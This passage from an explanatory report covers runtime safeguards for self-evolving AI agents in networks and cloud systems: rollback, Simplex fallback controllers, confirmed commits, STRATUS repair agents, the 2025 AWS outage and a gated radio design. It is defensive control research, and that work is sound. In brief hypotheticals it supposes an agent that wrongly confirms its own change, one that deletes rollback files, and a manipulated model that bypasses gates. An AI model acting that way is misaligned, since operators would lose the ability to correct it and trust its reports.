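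The researchers simulated 2,000 runs in which a program repeatedly adjusted a setting for a numerical calculation. When the program relied on a quick screening test, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of runs. With the stricter rule, it never did, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. By their method, zero errors in 2,000 runs is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.19 percent. An ordinary 5 percent test for each update, applied after screening, also produced no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the stricter rule, so this experiment supports careful confirmation more than the shrinking allowance.

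The allowance makes real improvements harder to detect as the agent gets older. In another calculation, a test limited to 512 observations detected a modest real improvement 28.7 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, but only 4.6 percent of the time with the tenth attempt's allowance. An operator would have to collect more evidence for each update or reject most of the good ones. The guarantee also covers only the average score, so a version could improve on average and still cause a rare disaster.

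### DarwinNet's falling failure curve

An operator could track failures across all versions instead of judging each one separately. Xu and Li (2026) propose this in *DarwinNet* for a network that writes its own protocols, the rules machines use to exchange data. When an existing protocol stops working, a language model generates a new one. The machines at both ends check it, agree to use it and swap it in within milliseconds. A fixed layer underneath restores a safe version if the new protocol uses too much traffic or computing power.

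Xu and Li track the failures with the Crow-AMSAA model, which engineers use for products that improve as testers find and fix faults. The expected total number of failures by time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*

where *λ* sets the scale and *β* shows the trend. (Xu and Li write *α* for *λ*.) If *β* is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate. Below 1 they are slowing down, and above 1 they are speeding up. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, for example, the model predicts about 63 failures in the first 1,000 cycles of communication and 33 in the next 1,000.

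The experiment was a computer simulation in which Xu and Li set *β* to 0.6 and generated the failures from the model. The failure rate fell along the expected curve, and they call this result "a formal verification" of reliability growth. But any *β* below 1 makes the failure rate fall in this model, so the simulation is only an illustration of what reliability growth in DarwinNet would look like, and isn't evidence that DarwinNet would become more reliable.

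They also measured the share of recent cycles that ran without help from the language model. It approached 100 percent within the first 200 cycles. When the researchers introduced an unfamiliar problem at cycle 1,000, the share dropped, then recovered within a few dozen cycles. But a high share doesn't prove that the network is working well, because a protocol that fails without anyone noticing also runs without the model's help.

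The model's main assumption is that the failure rate changes smoothly, which is doubtful when a system redesigns itself. Fixing faults in one design can lower the rate smoothly, but a new design may bring new faults. Suppose a redesign at cycle 1,000 sends the network in the example back to the start of its curve. It would have about 16 failures in the next 100 cycles, instead of the four the old curve predicted. The average since the beginning would rise only from 6.3 to 7.2 failures per 100 cycles, so after a long good record it would hide most of the deterioration.

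Crow-AMSAA could still be useful if an operator estimated *β* from real failures and started a new curve after each major redesign. But a design that lasts a week may not produce enough failures to fit a curve. The model also counts every failure equally, so if minor faults became rarer, *β* could stay below 1 even if one change cut off a whole region.

### MOSS, an agent with no second copy

Staging is relatively easy for antenna scripts because a network has thousands of cells. It is much harder for a single agent with one store of memory and one set of live sessions. MOSS, a system released in May 2026, rewrites the source code of such an agent. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through messaging services. They change the code because some faults, such as sending a message to the wrong place, lie outside the prompts and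 memory that most self-evolving agents can edit.

MOSS collects conversations that went badly and uses a coding agent to diagnose the fault, plan a repair and write it, with reviews of both the plan and the code. It then builds the new version and runs isolated copies of it on the tasks that failed. If the results are good enough, the user decides whether to install it.

A canary release would require running two versions at once while keeping each conversation on the right version and the saved memory consistent. Cai and colleagues judged that this didn't suit a single agent, so MOSS replaces the whole agent in one step and keeps the user's data. A separate program then checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, that the new version is running and responding. If three checks in a row succeed, the installation is complete. Otherwise, the program restores the last version known to work.

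These checks can catch a crash, but not a bad decision by software that is running normally. The isolated trials don't solve this, because they use neither the user's saved data nor live traffic. They also repeat only the tasks that failed before, so they could miss regressions in tasks that used to work, which Zhang's task-by-task comparison is meant to find.

In the published test, one round of rewriting raised the average score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. The pass mark was 0.75, and only one task passed in all three of its trials. The four tasks were two tasks, each in Chinese and English, and the researchers used the same tasks to guide the repair and to score it. They also approved the installation automatically, so the test did not show whether a user would have spotted a bad change.

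An operator with a single network-control agent could add a shadow stage by giving the new version a copy of the saved data and the same live inputs, while blocking its commands. This would test the new version under real conditions and show where its decisions differ from the old version's. The operator could then let the new version control a few cells at first, but only if the old version could keep running the rest without the two issuing conflicting commands.

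## Fallback and rollback when a change goes wrong

Rollback works well if the fault lies in the new version and little else has changed. MOSS relies on it when a new version fails to start. An operator can also switch to a fallback, which leaves the fault in place but keeps a simpler service running, or stop the system in a safe state, as the FAA did in November 2026 when it kept aircraft on the ground.

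Any fallback or rollback method can be unavailable when an operator needs it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact rollback. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, whoever is restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A network change can fail the last requirement within seconds, because other companies' routers start using a new route as soon as they receive it.

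Rollback can also destroy good work. In some of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a second writer edited a file after an agent had changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change erased the second writer's edit. Similarly, an agent that restores a router's settings from this morning could delete a security fix that an engineer installed at noon.

Even agreeing on which actions are reversible is hard. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rates 536 software tools for agents by how well their effects can be undone. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry. In 67 of the other 73 cases, Sufi judged the action harder to undo.

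Falling back to a simpler mode doesn't help if that mode depends on the part that failed, or if the system has deteriorated too far for the simpler mode to restore it. Stopping is safe only if the system has a state in which stopping does little harm. Mobile networks rarely have one. In 2024, for example, AT&T's network went into a protective mode that disconnected the company's users.

### A simple controller in reserve

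Control engineers have worked out the theory of fallback most fully. Their Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets an untrusted controller run a physical process while a trusted one waits in reserve. It has three parts:

- The complex controller normally runs the process. It performs well, but nobody has fully verified it.
- The safety controller is simpler, and engineers have verified in advance that it keeps the process within its limits.
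- The decision module watches the process and chooses which controller is in charge.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up. Engineers have also used Simplex in pacemakers, according to *S3A* (2012).

The decision module has to switch before the process reaches a limit, because the safety controller needs time to work. A state is admissible if it is within the limits. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the safety controller, taking over from there, would keep every later state admissible. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall ten metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable.

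*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to decide when to switch, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin for how fast the state can change between checks. With a switching delay, the rule for a single quantity is to switch when it reaches

*R* − *r*(*T* + *d*)

where *R* is the edge of the recoverable region, *r* is the fastest the quantity can grow, *T* is the time between checks and *d* is the delay.

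As an invented example, take an agent that decides how many phones may register with a network at once. The registration server crashes if its backlog exceeds 100,000 requests. The safety controller turns new requests away until the backlog clears, but up to 20,000 requests already on their way will still arrive. The edge of the recoverable region is therefore 80,000. The backlog can grow by at most 5,000 requests a second, the decision module checks it every second, and switching takes three seconds. The module must switch at

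80,000 − 5,000 × (1 + 3) = 60,000

In the worst case, the module measures a backlog just under 60,000 and leaves the agent in control. A second later the backlog is almost 65,000 and the module starts to switch. The backlog is almost 80,000 when the safety controller takes over, and the last requests bring it to just under 100,000. If switching took ten seconds, the threshold would drop to 25,000, and the agent would lose control while the server still had plenty of room. If it took 15 seconds, no backlog would be small enough for the module to safely leave the agent in control.

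The calculation doesn't depend on how good the agent is. That makes Simplex attractive for self-evolving agents, because an agent could rewrite itself every night without anyone repeating the safety argument. But the figure of 5,000 must be a limit the agent can't exceed, such as the capacity of a link. If engineers took it from the fastest growth they saw under an earlier version of the agent, a rewrite could make it wrong.

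The guarantee also fails if the safety controller or the decision module doesn't run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* therefore puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip, where malicious software on the main processor can't reach them. They need the same separation from an agent that can edit files.

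Finding the recoverable region is harder. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on designing a safe switching rule. If engineers draw the region too cautiously, the safety controller takes over when nothing is wrong. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues checked commands while the system runs, so that engineers don't have to verify the safety controller in advance. They proved that their design prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issue unsafe commands. These checks still need a good prediction of how the system will respond.

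Nobody has equations for how a national network will respond to a missing routing filter, whereas the physics of aircraft is well known. A single configuration command can also change a network by any amount, so there is no maximum rate of change from which to calculate a margin. Simplex therefore suits settings that change gradually, such as radio power or the number of phones admitted. It could have helped the simulated antenna optimiser described earlier, which kept re-optimising while it performed worse than the fixed array.

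### Changes that expire unless someone confirms them

Engineers who configure routers from a distance can lock themselves out. If a new filter blocks the engineer's own connection, the engineer can't send the command that would remove it. A feature called confirmed commit solves this by making reversal the default. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, a standard for configuring network equipment remotely, sets out how it works:

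1. The engineer prepares the new settings in a separate copy, which doesn't affect traffic.
2. A confirmed commit puts them into force and starts a timer, set to ten minutes unless the engineer chooses otherwise.
3. The engineer tests the network.
4. If all is well, the engineer sends a second commit to make the change permanent. If none arrives in time, the router restores the old settings.

The router also restores its previous settings if it restarts before the confirmation deadline or, by default, if the engineer's connection drops. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that the rollback restores access for operators locked out by a change. Nobody has to reach the router or find the fault first.

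Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on its core or distribution routers before the 2022 outage. Xona Partners could not determine whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers, where staff deleted the filter. The core routers crashed within minutes, possibly before a ten-minute rollback timer would have run out, and restoring the filter would not have restarted them.

A confirmed commit is only as reliable as the test run before confirmation, and the standard leaves the choice of test to the user. At Optus, an engineer who tested the locked gateway with an ordinary call would probably have confirmed the change, because ordinary calls soon connected by another route. An agent could also misjudge its own change and confirm it. It would be safer to have a separate program, which the agent can't edit, confirm the change only after a test emergency call connects.

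On shared equipment, the reversal can wipe out changes that other people made in the meantime, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration first. Changing several devices is harder still, and the standard calls full transactions across them "prohibitively expensive". For example, an agent might change 30 routers, confirm the changes on 29 and then lose contact with the last. That router would go back to its old settings while the others kept the new ones, a combination that nobody had tested. The standard advises locking all the devices, saving a copy of each configuration, and making the changes permanent only after every test has passed. This shortens the period in which such a split can happen but doesn't remove it.

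*ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested interfaces of this kind with agents in a small pilot. Interfaces that handled more of the transaction for the agent made it more likely to finish its task, but didn't change how often it harmed other customers' networks. In runs with injected faults, the agents gave up instead of damaging those networks, although there were only four such runs for each interface. The routers also kept customers' networks separate, which limited the damage an agent could do.

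### Repair agents built around undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud systems without human help. The agents change a running system, but they don't rewrite themselves. One detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth reverses the repair if it makes things worse.

Their safety rule is "transactional no-regression", which means that a completed repair attempt never leaves the system in a worse state than it was in before. They measure how bad a state is with a severity score:

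*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of broken service guarantees, *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Before each attempt, the repair agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent goes back through the recorded changes in reverse order. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these scores:

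| Attempted repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep the change |
| Upgrade a program in steps | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep the change |
| Upgrade it with a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo, returning to 15 |

Each attempt either ends with a severity score no higher than the one it started with or returns the system to its earlier state. So after any number of attempts, the severity can't exceed its original value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands.

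The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In the faulty upgrade, the severity doubles to 30 before the undo agent acts. Chen and colleagues say that an aborted attempt leaves no trace in the "externally visible" states, meaning the states the other agents see, but customers would still experience the failure. The rule also compares scores once the last command finishes, so it would miss a fault that takes hours to develop.

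Exact undo is the hardest assumption to meet. STRATUS moves files to a backup instead of deleting them, and its designers try to block any command that it can't reverse. They admit that perfect undo remains difficult when applications keep their own data or have interacted with outside systems. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running self-extending agents, states the same limit on its own undo function: it "cannot recall what the world already saw". *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because people can inspect the undo steps only after the agent has acted, and proposes working them out beforehand. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, include any kind of rollback.

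Undo made STRATUS much better at repairs. With GPT-4o, it solved nine of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, while the best competing agent solved six. STRATUS solved two when Chen and colleagues allowed it only one attempt per problem, and three when they let it retry without undoing its failed attempts. Failed repairs apparently left the system harder to fix. The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is large.

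The result on a second benchmark, ITBench, is less convincing. STRATUS solved half of its 18 problems, compared with about 9 percent for the competing agent, but it solved eight of these by restarting the failing programs one by one. That worked only because the simulated faults disappeared on a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work on a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

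Some of the same researchers later built a harder test, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). They ran agents on 90 problems and checked whether the fault itself was gone, not just the alert. They compared STRATUS with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same model in both. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent repaired, with and without brief, unrelated disturbances in the background.

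| Problems | Disturbances | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | No | 78.5 | 75.6 |
| All 90 | Yes | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| 13 new kinds of failure | No | 59.0 | 74.4 |
| 13 new kinds of failure | Yes | 30.8 | 76.9 |

STRATUS was slightly ahead overall when there were no distractions, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo and retry, but it was far behind when there were. They observed that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. The severity rule may also be partly to blame, although they didn't test this. Live networks constantly have unrelated disturbances, and if one sets off new alerts during a good repair, the score rises and STRATUS undoes the repair.

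In the runs without disturbances, STRATUS also fixed about 62 percent of the failures it had misdiagnosed. These fixes restore service sooner, but engineers who rely on the agent's diagnosis may then look for the cause in the wrong place.

Other designs rely less on undoing changes. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), the agent can only propose combinations of seven types of repair action, and a separate program checks each proposal before running it. Evidence from real operations is scarce for all these designs. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, most of the evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes from test systems and software repositories.

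### The AWS outage of October 2025

STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time. On 19 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, changed the same record at the same time and started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. Both processes were conventional automation with fixed rules, not AI agents.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. Software known as the Planner regularly writes new plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of a program called the Enactor install them. The copies run independently in separate locations so that one can carry on if another fails. That night, this happened:

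1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the installed one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor installed the latest one and began deleting old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the latest plan with its own much older one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that older plan, although it was now in use.

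This emptied DynamoDB's address record for the Northern Virginia region, and new connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from installing another plan. Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the records manually by 2:25 a.m.

An AI agent could easily make the same mistake, because it may check the network, spend several minutes deciding what to do, and then act on what it saw earlier. Repeating the check at the moment it writes the change would prevent this, as would a lock that keeps others from making changes in the meantime. The clean-up process also needed a rule against deleting the plan in use. Operators need a similar rule for the last-known-good version, or an agent clearing out old files may delete the one they need for rollback.

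Other parts of the cloud were still failing after the addresses were restored. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. EC2's management software holds a temporary lease on each server and can't start new virtual machines there without one. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

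Then an automatic failover made things worse by taking working capacity out of service. The health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, had begun testing new virtual machines before their network settings arrived. Healthy equipment kept failing and then passing the checks, which overloaded the checking system and triggered the failover. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors.

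The customer support website switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because its account system returned wrong information. The website's designers had prepared only for the account system failing to respond.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after engineers repaired the original fault. The company switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and new tests of the lease recovery process.

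### What a fallback needs

A fallback has to be independent of whatever failed. When Rogers lost remote access to its routers in 2022, its staff also lost much of their ability to talk to each other, because they used the company's own phone and internet services. Its operations centre had no backup connection through another company, and Rogers only began sending out competitors' SIM cards, so that its engineers could make calls, nearly five hours into the outage. It has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections. AWS also had to repair some of its internal tools before recovery could continue. Its three Enactors ran in separate locations, but a single inconsistency in the system stopped them all. A fallback for a self-evolving agent would have a similar weakness if it used the same model, read the agent's memory or ran a script that the agent could edit.

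Operators also have to test their fallbacks regularly. Xona Partners took the missing backup connections as a sign that Rogers had not thoroughly practised its recovery plan. But Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021 and successfully let subscribers back onto the mobile network gradually, so that their phones didn't overwhelm it by all reconnecting at once. AWS was not similarly prepared to renew leases on a whole region's servers. A test with a handful of servers would probably have passed, so a realistic test has to include the load that follows a large failure.

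Operators need to test the fallback as often as the agent changes itself. If each weekly rewrite has a 1 percent chance of breaking the fallback without anyone noticing, the chance that it is broken after a year is 1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41 percent, so an annual drill would be far too infrequent. An operator could instead require a successful switch to the fallback before deploying each new version.

Even an unchanged fallback can stop working as the system around it changes. An old version of an agent may be unable to read files that a newer one wrote, or may have no record of cells that the operator has added since. Restoring the agent also doesn't restore the network. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's own information can always be rolled back, but its effects on the outside world can be only partly reversed. If an operator restores an agent's memory to Monday's version, the agent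 loses its record of the changes it made on Tuesday, which may still be in force. The operator therefore needs a separate log of changes to the network, and the restored agent should check the network against that log before doing anything else.

Finally, the operator needs people who can still run the fallback. AWS's engineers had to repair the address record because its automation could not. At Rogers, the incident team narrowed the cause to two change tickets, but technicians at first concentrated on the core routers instead of the distribution routers where the filter had been. The two groups of routers came from different manufacturers, whose specialists were not actively involved early on. An agent that makes thousands of changes a week would leave many more tickets to sort through, and engineers who rarely configure a router themselves will probably get slower at it. Staff could run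 a small part of the network on the fallback every few weeks to test both the equipment and their own skills, though customers in that area would get the simpler service during the drill.

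## A radio design in which the agent chooses only among tested components

Engineers can rehearse a fallback much more thoroughly if the agent can only switch among components they have already tested. *Agent-Native Metamorphic Communication Fabric* (Jienan Chen, 2026) bases a radio design on that restriction. An agent monitors a radio link and picks a different setting, algorithm or signal format when conditions change. It installs each change with a named fallback, and it can't write a new component and put it on the air.

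### Three levels of change

Chen sorts changes by how much of the radio they affect. (These levels are separate from TM Forum's levels of autonomy.)

| Level | What the agent changes | What stays fixed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, such as how many bits each symbol carries | The protocol, the waveform and the structure of the algorithms | The last parameters that worked |
| 2 | The receiver's method of solving its equations | The protocol, the waveform and the equations | The direct, exact method |
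| 3 | The waveform, or how users share it | The promised service, the legal limits and the safety interface | The previous waveform and radio settings |

At level 1, the agent might put more bits into each symbol when the signal is strong. When the channel changes quickly, it might send more pilots, which are known signals the receiver uses to estimate how the channel has distorted the rest of the transmission.

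Level 2 concerns a receiver with many antennas, which receives several data streams mixed together and separates them by solving a set of equations. The direct method solves the equations exactly. Two other methods, Jacobi and conjugate gradient, require less computation because they start with a rough answer and improve it over a few rounds. The transmitter works the same way whichever method the receiver uses.

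Level 3 changes the waveform, the form of the signal itself, so both ends must switch together. Chen registers five options:

- CP-OFDM, the main 5G waveform
- SC-FDMA, which wastes less power in a phone's amplifier
- OTFS, which copes with fast movement
- filtered OFDM, which leaks less into neighbouring frequencies
- SCMA over OFDM, which fits in more users than there are separate channels for them

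A small version of level 3 already exists. According to *Debunking Seven Myths about 5G New Radio* (2019), 5G uses CP-OFDM in both directions and allows DFT-S-OFDM, another name for SC-FDMA, from phone to base station. *AI-Assisted Dynamic Port and Waveform Switching for Enhancing UL Coverage* (2024) describes a rule for switching between them, with a margin that stops the phone from flipping back and forth. If the threshold were 5 decibels and the margin 2, the phone would change waveform when its signal quality fell below 5 decibels and change back only when it rose above 7. Chen's agent uses a similar margin and also accounts for the time and energy each switch takes. OTFS and SCMA would need a new standard and phones that can handle them.

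### Gates first, usefulness second

The agent discards every option that fails a gate and takes the most useful of the rest. If *s* is the current state of the link and *A*(*s*) is the set of registered options, the survivors are

*F*(*s*) = {*a* in *A*(*s*) : *g*ⱼ(*a*, *s*) = 1 for every gate *j*}

where *g*ⱼ is 1 if the option passes gate *j* and 0 if it fails. The agent then chooses

the *a* in *F*(*s*) with the largest *U*(*a*, *s*)

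where *U* combines speed, energy, delay and other measures, weighted for the task. If no option survives, the agent keeps or returns to a registered baseline chosen for its low risk.

With a weighted score alone, enough speed can outweigh any fixed penalty for lost data. Suppose option A carries 60 megabits a second and loses 5 percent of its data blocks, while option B carries 40 and loses 0.5 percent. A score that gives one point per megabit and subtracts two for each percent lost ranks A first, 50 to 39. Raising the penalty to five points puts B ahead, 37.5 to 35, but a third option with 100 megabits and the same 5 percent loss as A would score 75. A gate that allows at most 1 percent loss rejects both A and the third option, whatever their speed.

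In Chen's level 1 simulation, the fastest setting reached 63 megabits a second but got 3.6 percent of bits wrong. It failed the reliability gate, and the agent chose a setting that reached 42 megabits a second with 0.8 percent of bits wrong.

The gates also allow for uncertain measurements by adding a safety margin to each estimate before comparing it with the limit. In Chen's design, if the estimated loss is 0.8 percent with an uncertainty of 0.15 percentage points, and the margin is twice the uncertainty, the agent treats the loss as 1.1 percent and rejects the option.

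People still decide how strict each gate is, so "passed every gate" meant different things in different scenarios. In the easiest level 2 scenario, a method failed with a signal error of 13.4 percent even though it made no bit errors. In the hardest, a method passed with a signal error of 60 percent and 9.4 percent of bits wrong. Chen calls the gate in the hardest scenario "loose", though it may have been reasonable, since even the exact method did little better there.

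### From manifest to monitoring

Suppose a phone is on a train that is picking up speed, and the agent wants to move the link from CP-OFDM to OTFS. It first fills in a manifest, a record that lists:

- the change's identifier and its level
- a hash, or digital fingerprint, which reveals any alteration to the code
- the form of the inputs and outputs
- the computing power, memory, radio hardware and cooling that the component needs
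- the moment at which the change takes effect
- the verified fallback, here CP-OFDM

The change then goes through four phases:

1. **Prepare.** The system checks the hash, the memory and the longest time the component can take to run. It also checks that the other end can use OTFS and that the fallback is available.
2. **Shadow evaluation.** OTFS runs on a digital twin, on recorded signals or on copies of live ones, without permission to transmit.
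3. **Commit.** Both ends acknowledge the same manifest and switch at the start of an agreed frame.
4. **Monitor.** The system compares new measurements with the limits under which it admitted OTFS, and rolls back if a gate fails.

Shadow evaluation is much stronger at level 2 than at level 3. Two receiver methods can process the same live signal, so engineers can compare their outputs directly. But a waveform in a shadow test isn't transmitted over the real channel, so the test depends on how well the simulation models that channel.

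Naming the fallback in advance is especially useful when both ends of a link have to switch. If OTFS doesn't get through, neither end can use it to tell the other to switch back. Because both hold the manifest, each could return to CP-OFDM on its own after a set time without contact.

Standards for AI on the radio link are moving in the same direction. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) reports that Release 19 of the 3GPP specifications added functions for selecting, switching and monitoring AI models and for falling back from them. It finds the standards much less explicit about how quickly a correction must take effect once monitoring shows a problem. Chen proposes letting fast hardware checks trigger the fallback locally, without waiting for the agent. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) proposes a framework in which the base station decides on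 any change visible to the other end of the link, and the phone may request a fallback.

### A language model may propose but not install

Chen would let a language model suggest options, write code and diagnose failed tests. But the part of the system that handles live signals runs only signed components from the registry, and the model can't bypass the gates. A mistaken or manipulated model could still propose a poor option, but as long as it has no access to the signing key, the damage would be limited to what the registered components can do.

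The principle goes back to the Simplex architecture, as *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) notes. *Autonomy in Check* (2026) tests it on network security, with a separate "governor" that accepts or rejects each action a planner proposes. The governor works the same way whether the planner follows fixed rules or uses a language model. The trial was tiny, with one Raspberry Pi enforcing the rules for three devices on a 5G connection. It also revealed a short delay between each approval and the new policy taking effect, which stricter approval can't remove.

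Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, find the same division across their field. In the systems they reviewed, language models interpret requests and draft changes, while the authority to make a change stays outside the model. They also rate how far each system adapts, from A0 for fixed behaviour to A3 for updating its own models or strategies while running. Of 18 recent systems, they rate 17 as A0 or A1, one as A2 and none as A3.

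In *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026), a language model observes a working 5G core and makes decisions within fixed limits. But those decisions route artificial events, and the prototype never reconfigures the core.

### What the simulations found

Chen's experiments used a fixed program to try each registered option, without a language model or a live radio. Using a fixed program makes the results reproducible but leaves the behaviour of a language-model agent untested.

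At level 2, Chen compared eight versions of the three methods in three scenarios, with 700 channel blocks in each. A channel block is a short stretch of transmission during which the channel stays the same. The table shows the default the agent chose and its savings relative to the direct method.

| Scenario | Method chosen | Bits wrong | Energy saved | Delay saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Jacobi, three rounds | 0 | 67.1% | 73.3% |
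| Intermediate | Conjugate gradient, five rounds | 2.4% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Harsh | Direct | 9.0% | None | None |

The savings come from an analytical model that counts a chip's operations and estimates the resources each one uses. Nobody measured the savings on hardware. The model leaves out work that all three methods share, such as estimating the channel and setting up the equations, so the receiver as a whole would save less than 67.1 percent.

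Jacobi takes little computation, but its errors can grow quickly outside its range. In the harsh scenario, its error was almost five times the size of the signal after two rounds and more than 76 times after four. A second, faster check therefore examines every block and switches to a more reliable method when it detects signs of trouble. It switched on 11 of the 700 favourable blocks and 65 of the 700 intermediate ones, where it reduced the share of wrong bits from 2.36 to 2.12 percent.

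Chen points out that this fallback needs spare capacity. Suppose 100 users share one direct solver. At the intermediate rate, an average of about nine would need it at once. But if conditions worsen for everyone at the same time, all 100 may need it, and a solver built for nine would miss its deadlines. AWS had much the same problem during its 2025 recovery, when too many servers tried to renew their leases together.

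At level 3, Chen tried all five waveforms in five situations. The agent chose a different waveform each time, but in three of the situations only one waveform passed the gates, so those choices don't demonstrate the agent's judgement. At high speed, for example, every waveform except OTFS lost all its data. These loss rates, like the delay and power figures, come from analytical models. Chen generated actual signals only to measure their peaks and how much they leaked into neighbouring frequencies.

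In the same results, none of the five waveforms passed in more than two situations, so none would be a safe baseline everywhere. Chen is inconsistent about what the agent should do when nothing passes. Under the main rule it returns to the baseline, but under the step-by-step procedure for level 3 it minimises "violated gates and risk", which could mean installing the least bad option. In the situation with fragmented spectrum, only filtered OFDM kept its leakage within the limit. If filtered OFDM were unavailable, an agent following the level 3 procedure could choose a waveform that breaks only one gate but interferes with a neighbour's service. A safer design might reduce power or stop transmitting, if the service can tolerate that.

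### Is this still self-evolution?

The radio could be called self-evolving because it replaces its own algorithms, and even its waveform, while in service and without a person approving each change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets a fairly inclusive standard, covering everything from "proto-evolution", such as improving prompts with feedback, to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves. Chen's design also learns from failure in one respect. If a component repeatedly triggers the fallback, the system stops using it in those conditions and sends the evidence to the developers.

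However, Gao and colleagues also require experience to have a lasting effect on how the agent behaves. Switching methods doesn't meet that test, because the agent would make the same choice if it met the same channel again. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires the agent to make its own tools, so that the set of things it can do keeps growing. Chen's agent chooses from a fixed set, which *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (2014) calls closed adaptation, as opposed to open adaptation, in which a system can gain new actions while it runs.

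*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different team, offers a useful middle position. It defines an agent as evolving when its experience updates something it stores and reuses, whether or not it writes new tools. By that standard, withdrawing a component after repeated failures would count, but choosing among fixed components would not. The reported simulations of the radio design don't include any withdrawals, so they are better described as tests of adaptation. The full design, which allows withdrawals, would be self-evolving in a narrow sense.

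Limiting the agent's choices helps safety. Unlike code that an agent keeps rewriting, a registered component stays the same, so its track record keeps growing as long as conditions stay similar. Engineers can also measure each component's slowest run and test every switch between components, since five waveforms allow only 5 × 4 = 20 switches.

That number rises quickly when the levels combine. The level 1 values that Chen registers allow 48 combinations. If all of them worked with all five waveforms, there would be 240 configurations and 57,360 possible switches between them. Chen tested the levels separately. Unless an operator limited the combinations, even a closed set could be too large to test completely.

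The main disadvantage is that the agent can't meet a need if nobody has registered a component for it. If Chen had left out OTFS, the agent would have recognised that the fast-moving link was failing but couldn't have fixed it. The antenna optimiser that rebuilt itself in simulation is more open-ended because it could train a new model when the old one no longer fitted. But Zhao and colleagues, who built it, list malicious code and unverified tools among the risks of agents that update themselves.

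### Generating components offline

A middle course is to let AI invent components offline and register only those that pass testing. Chen suggests this too, using failures in service to guide the search for new components.

The first half of that process already works in simulation. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Telco Engineer, a system from NVIDIA. A user supplies a problem and an evaluator, which the agents can run but not edit. The agents return a range of algorithms, some more accurate and others faster, and the user picks one. For OTFS, the system found receiver algorithms that beat the best-known ones and had 3.6 times less delay than the strongest of them.

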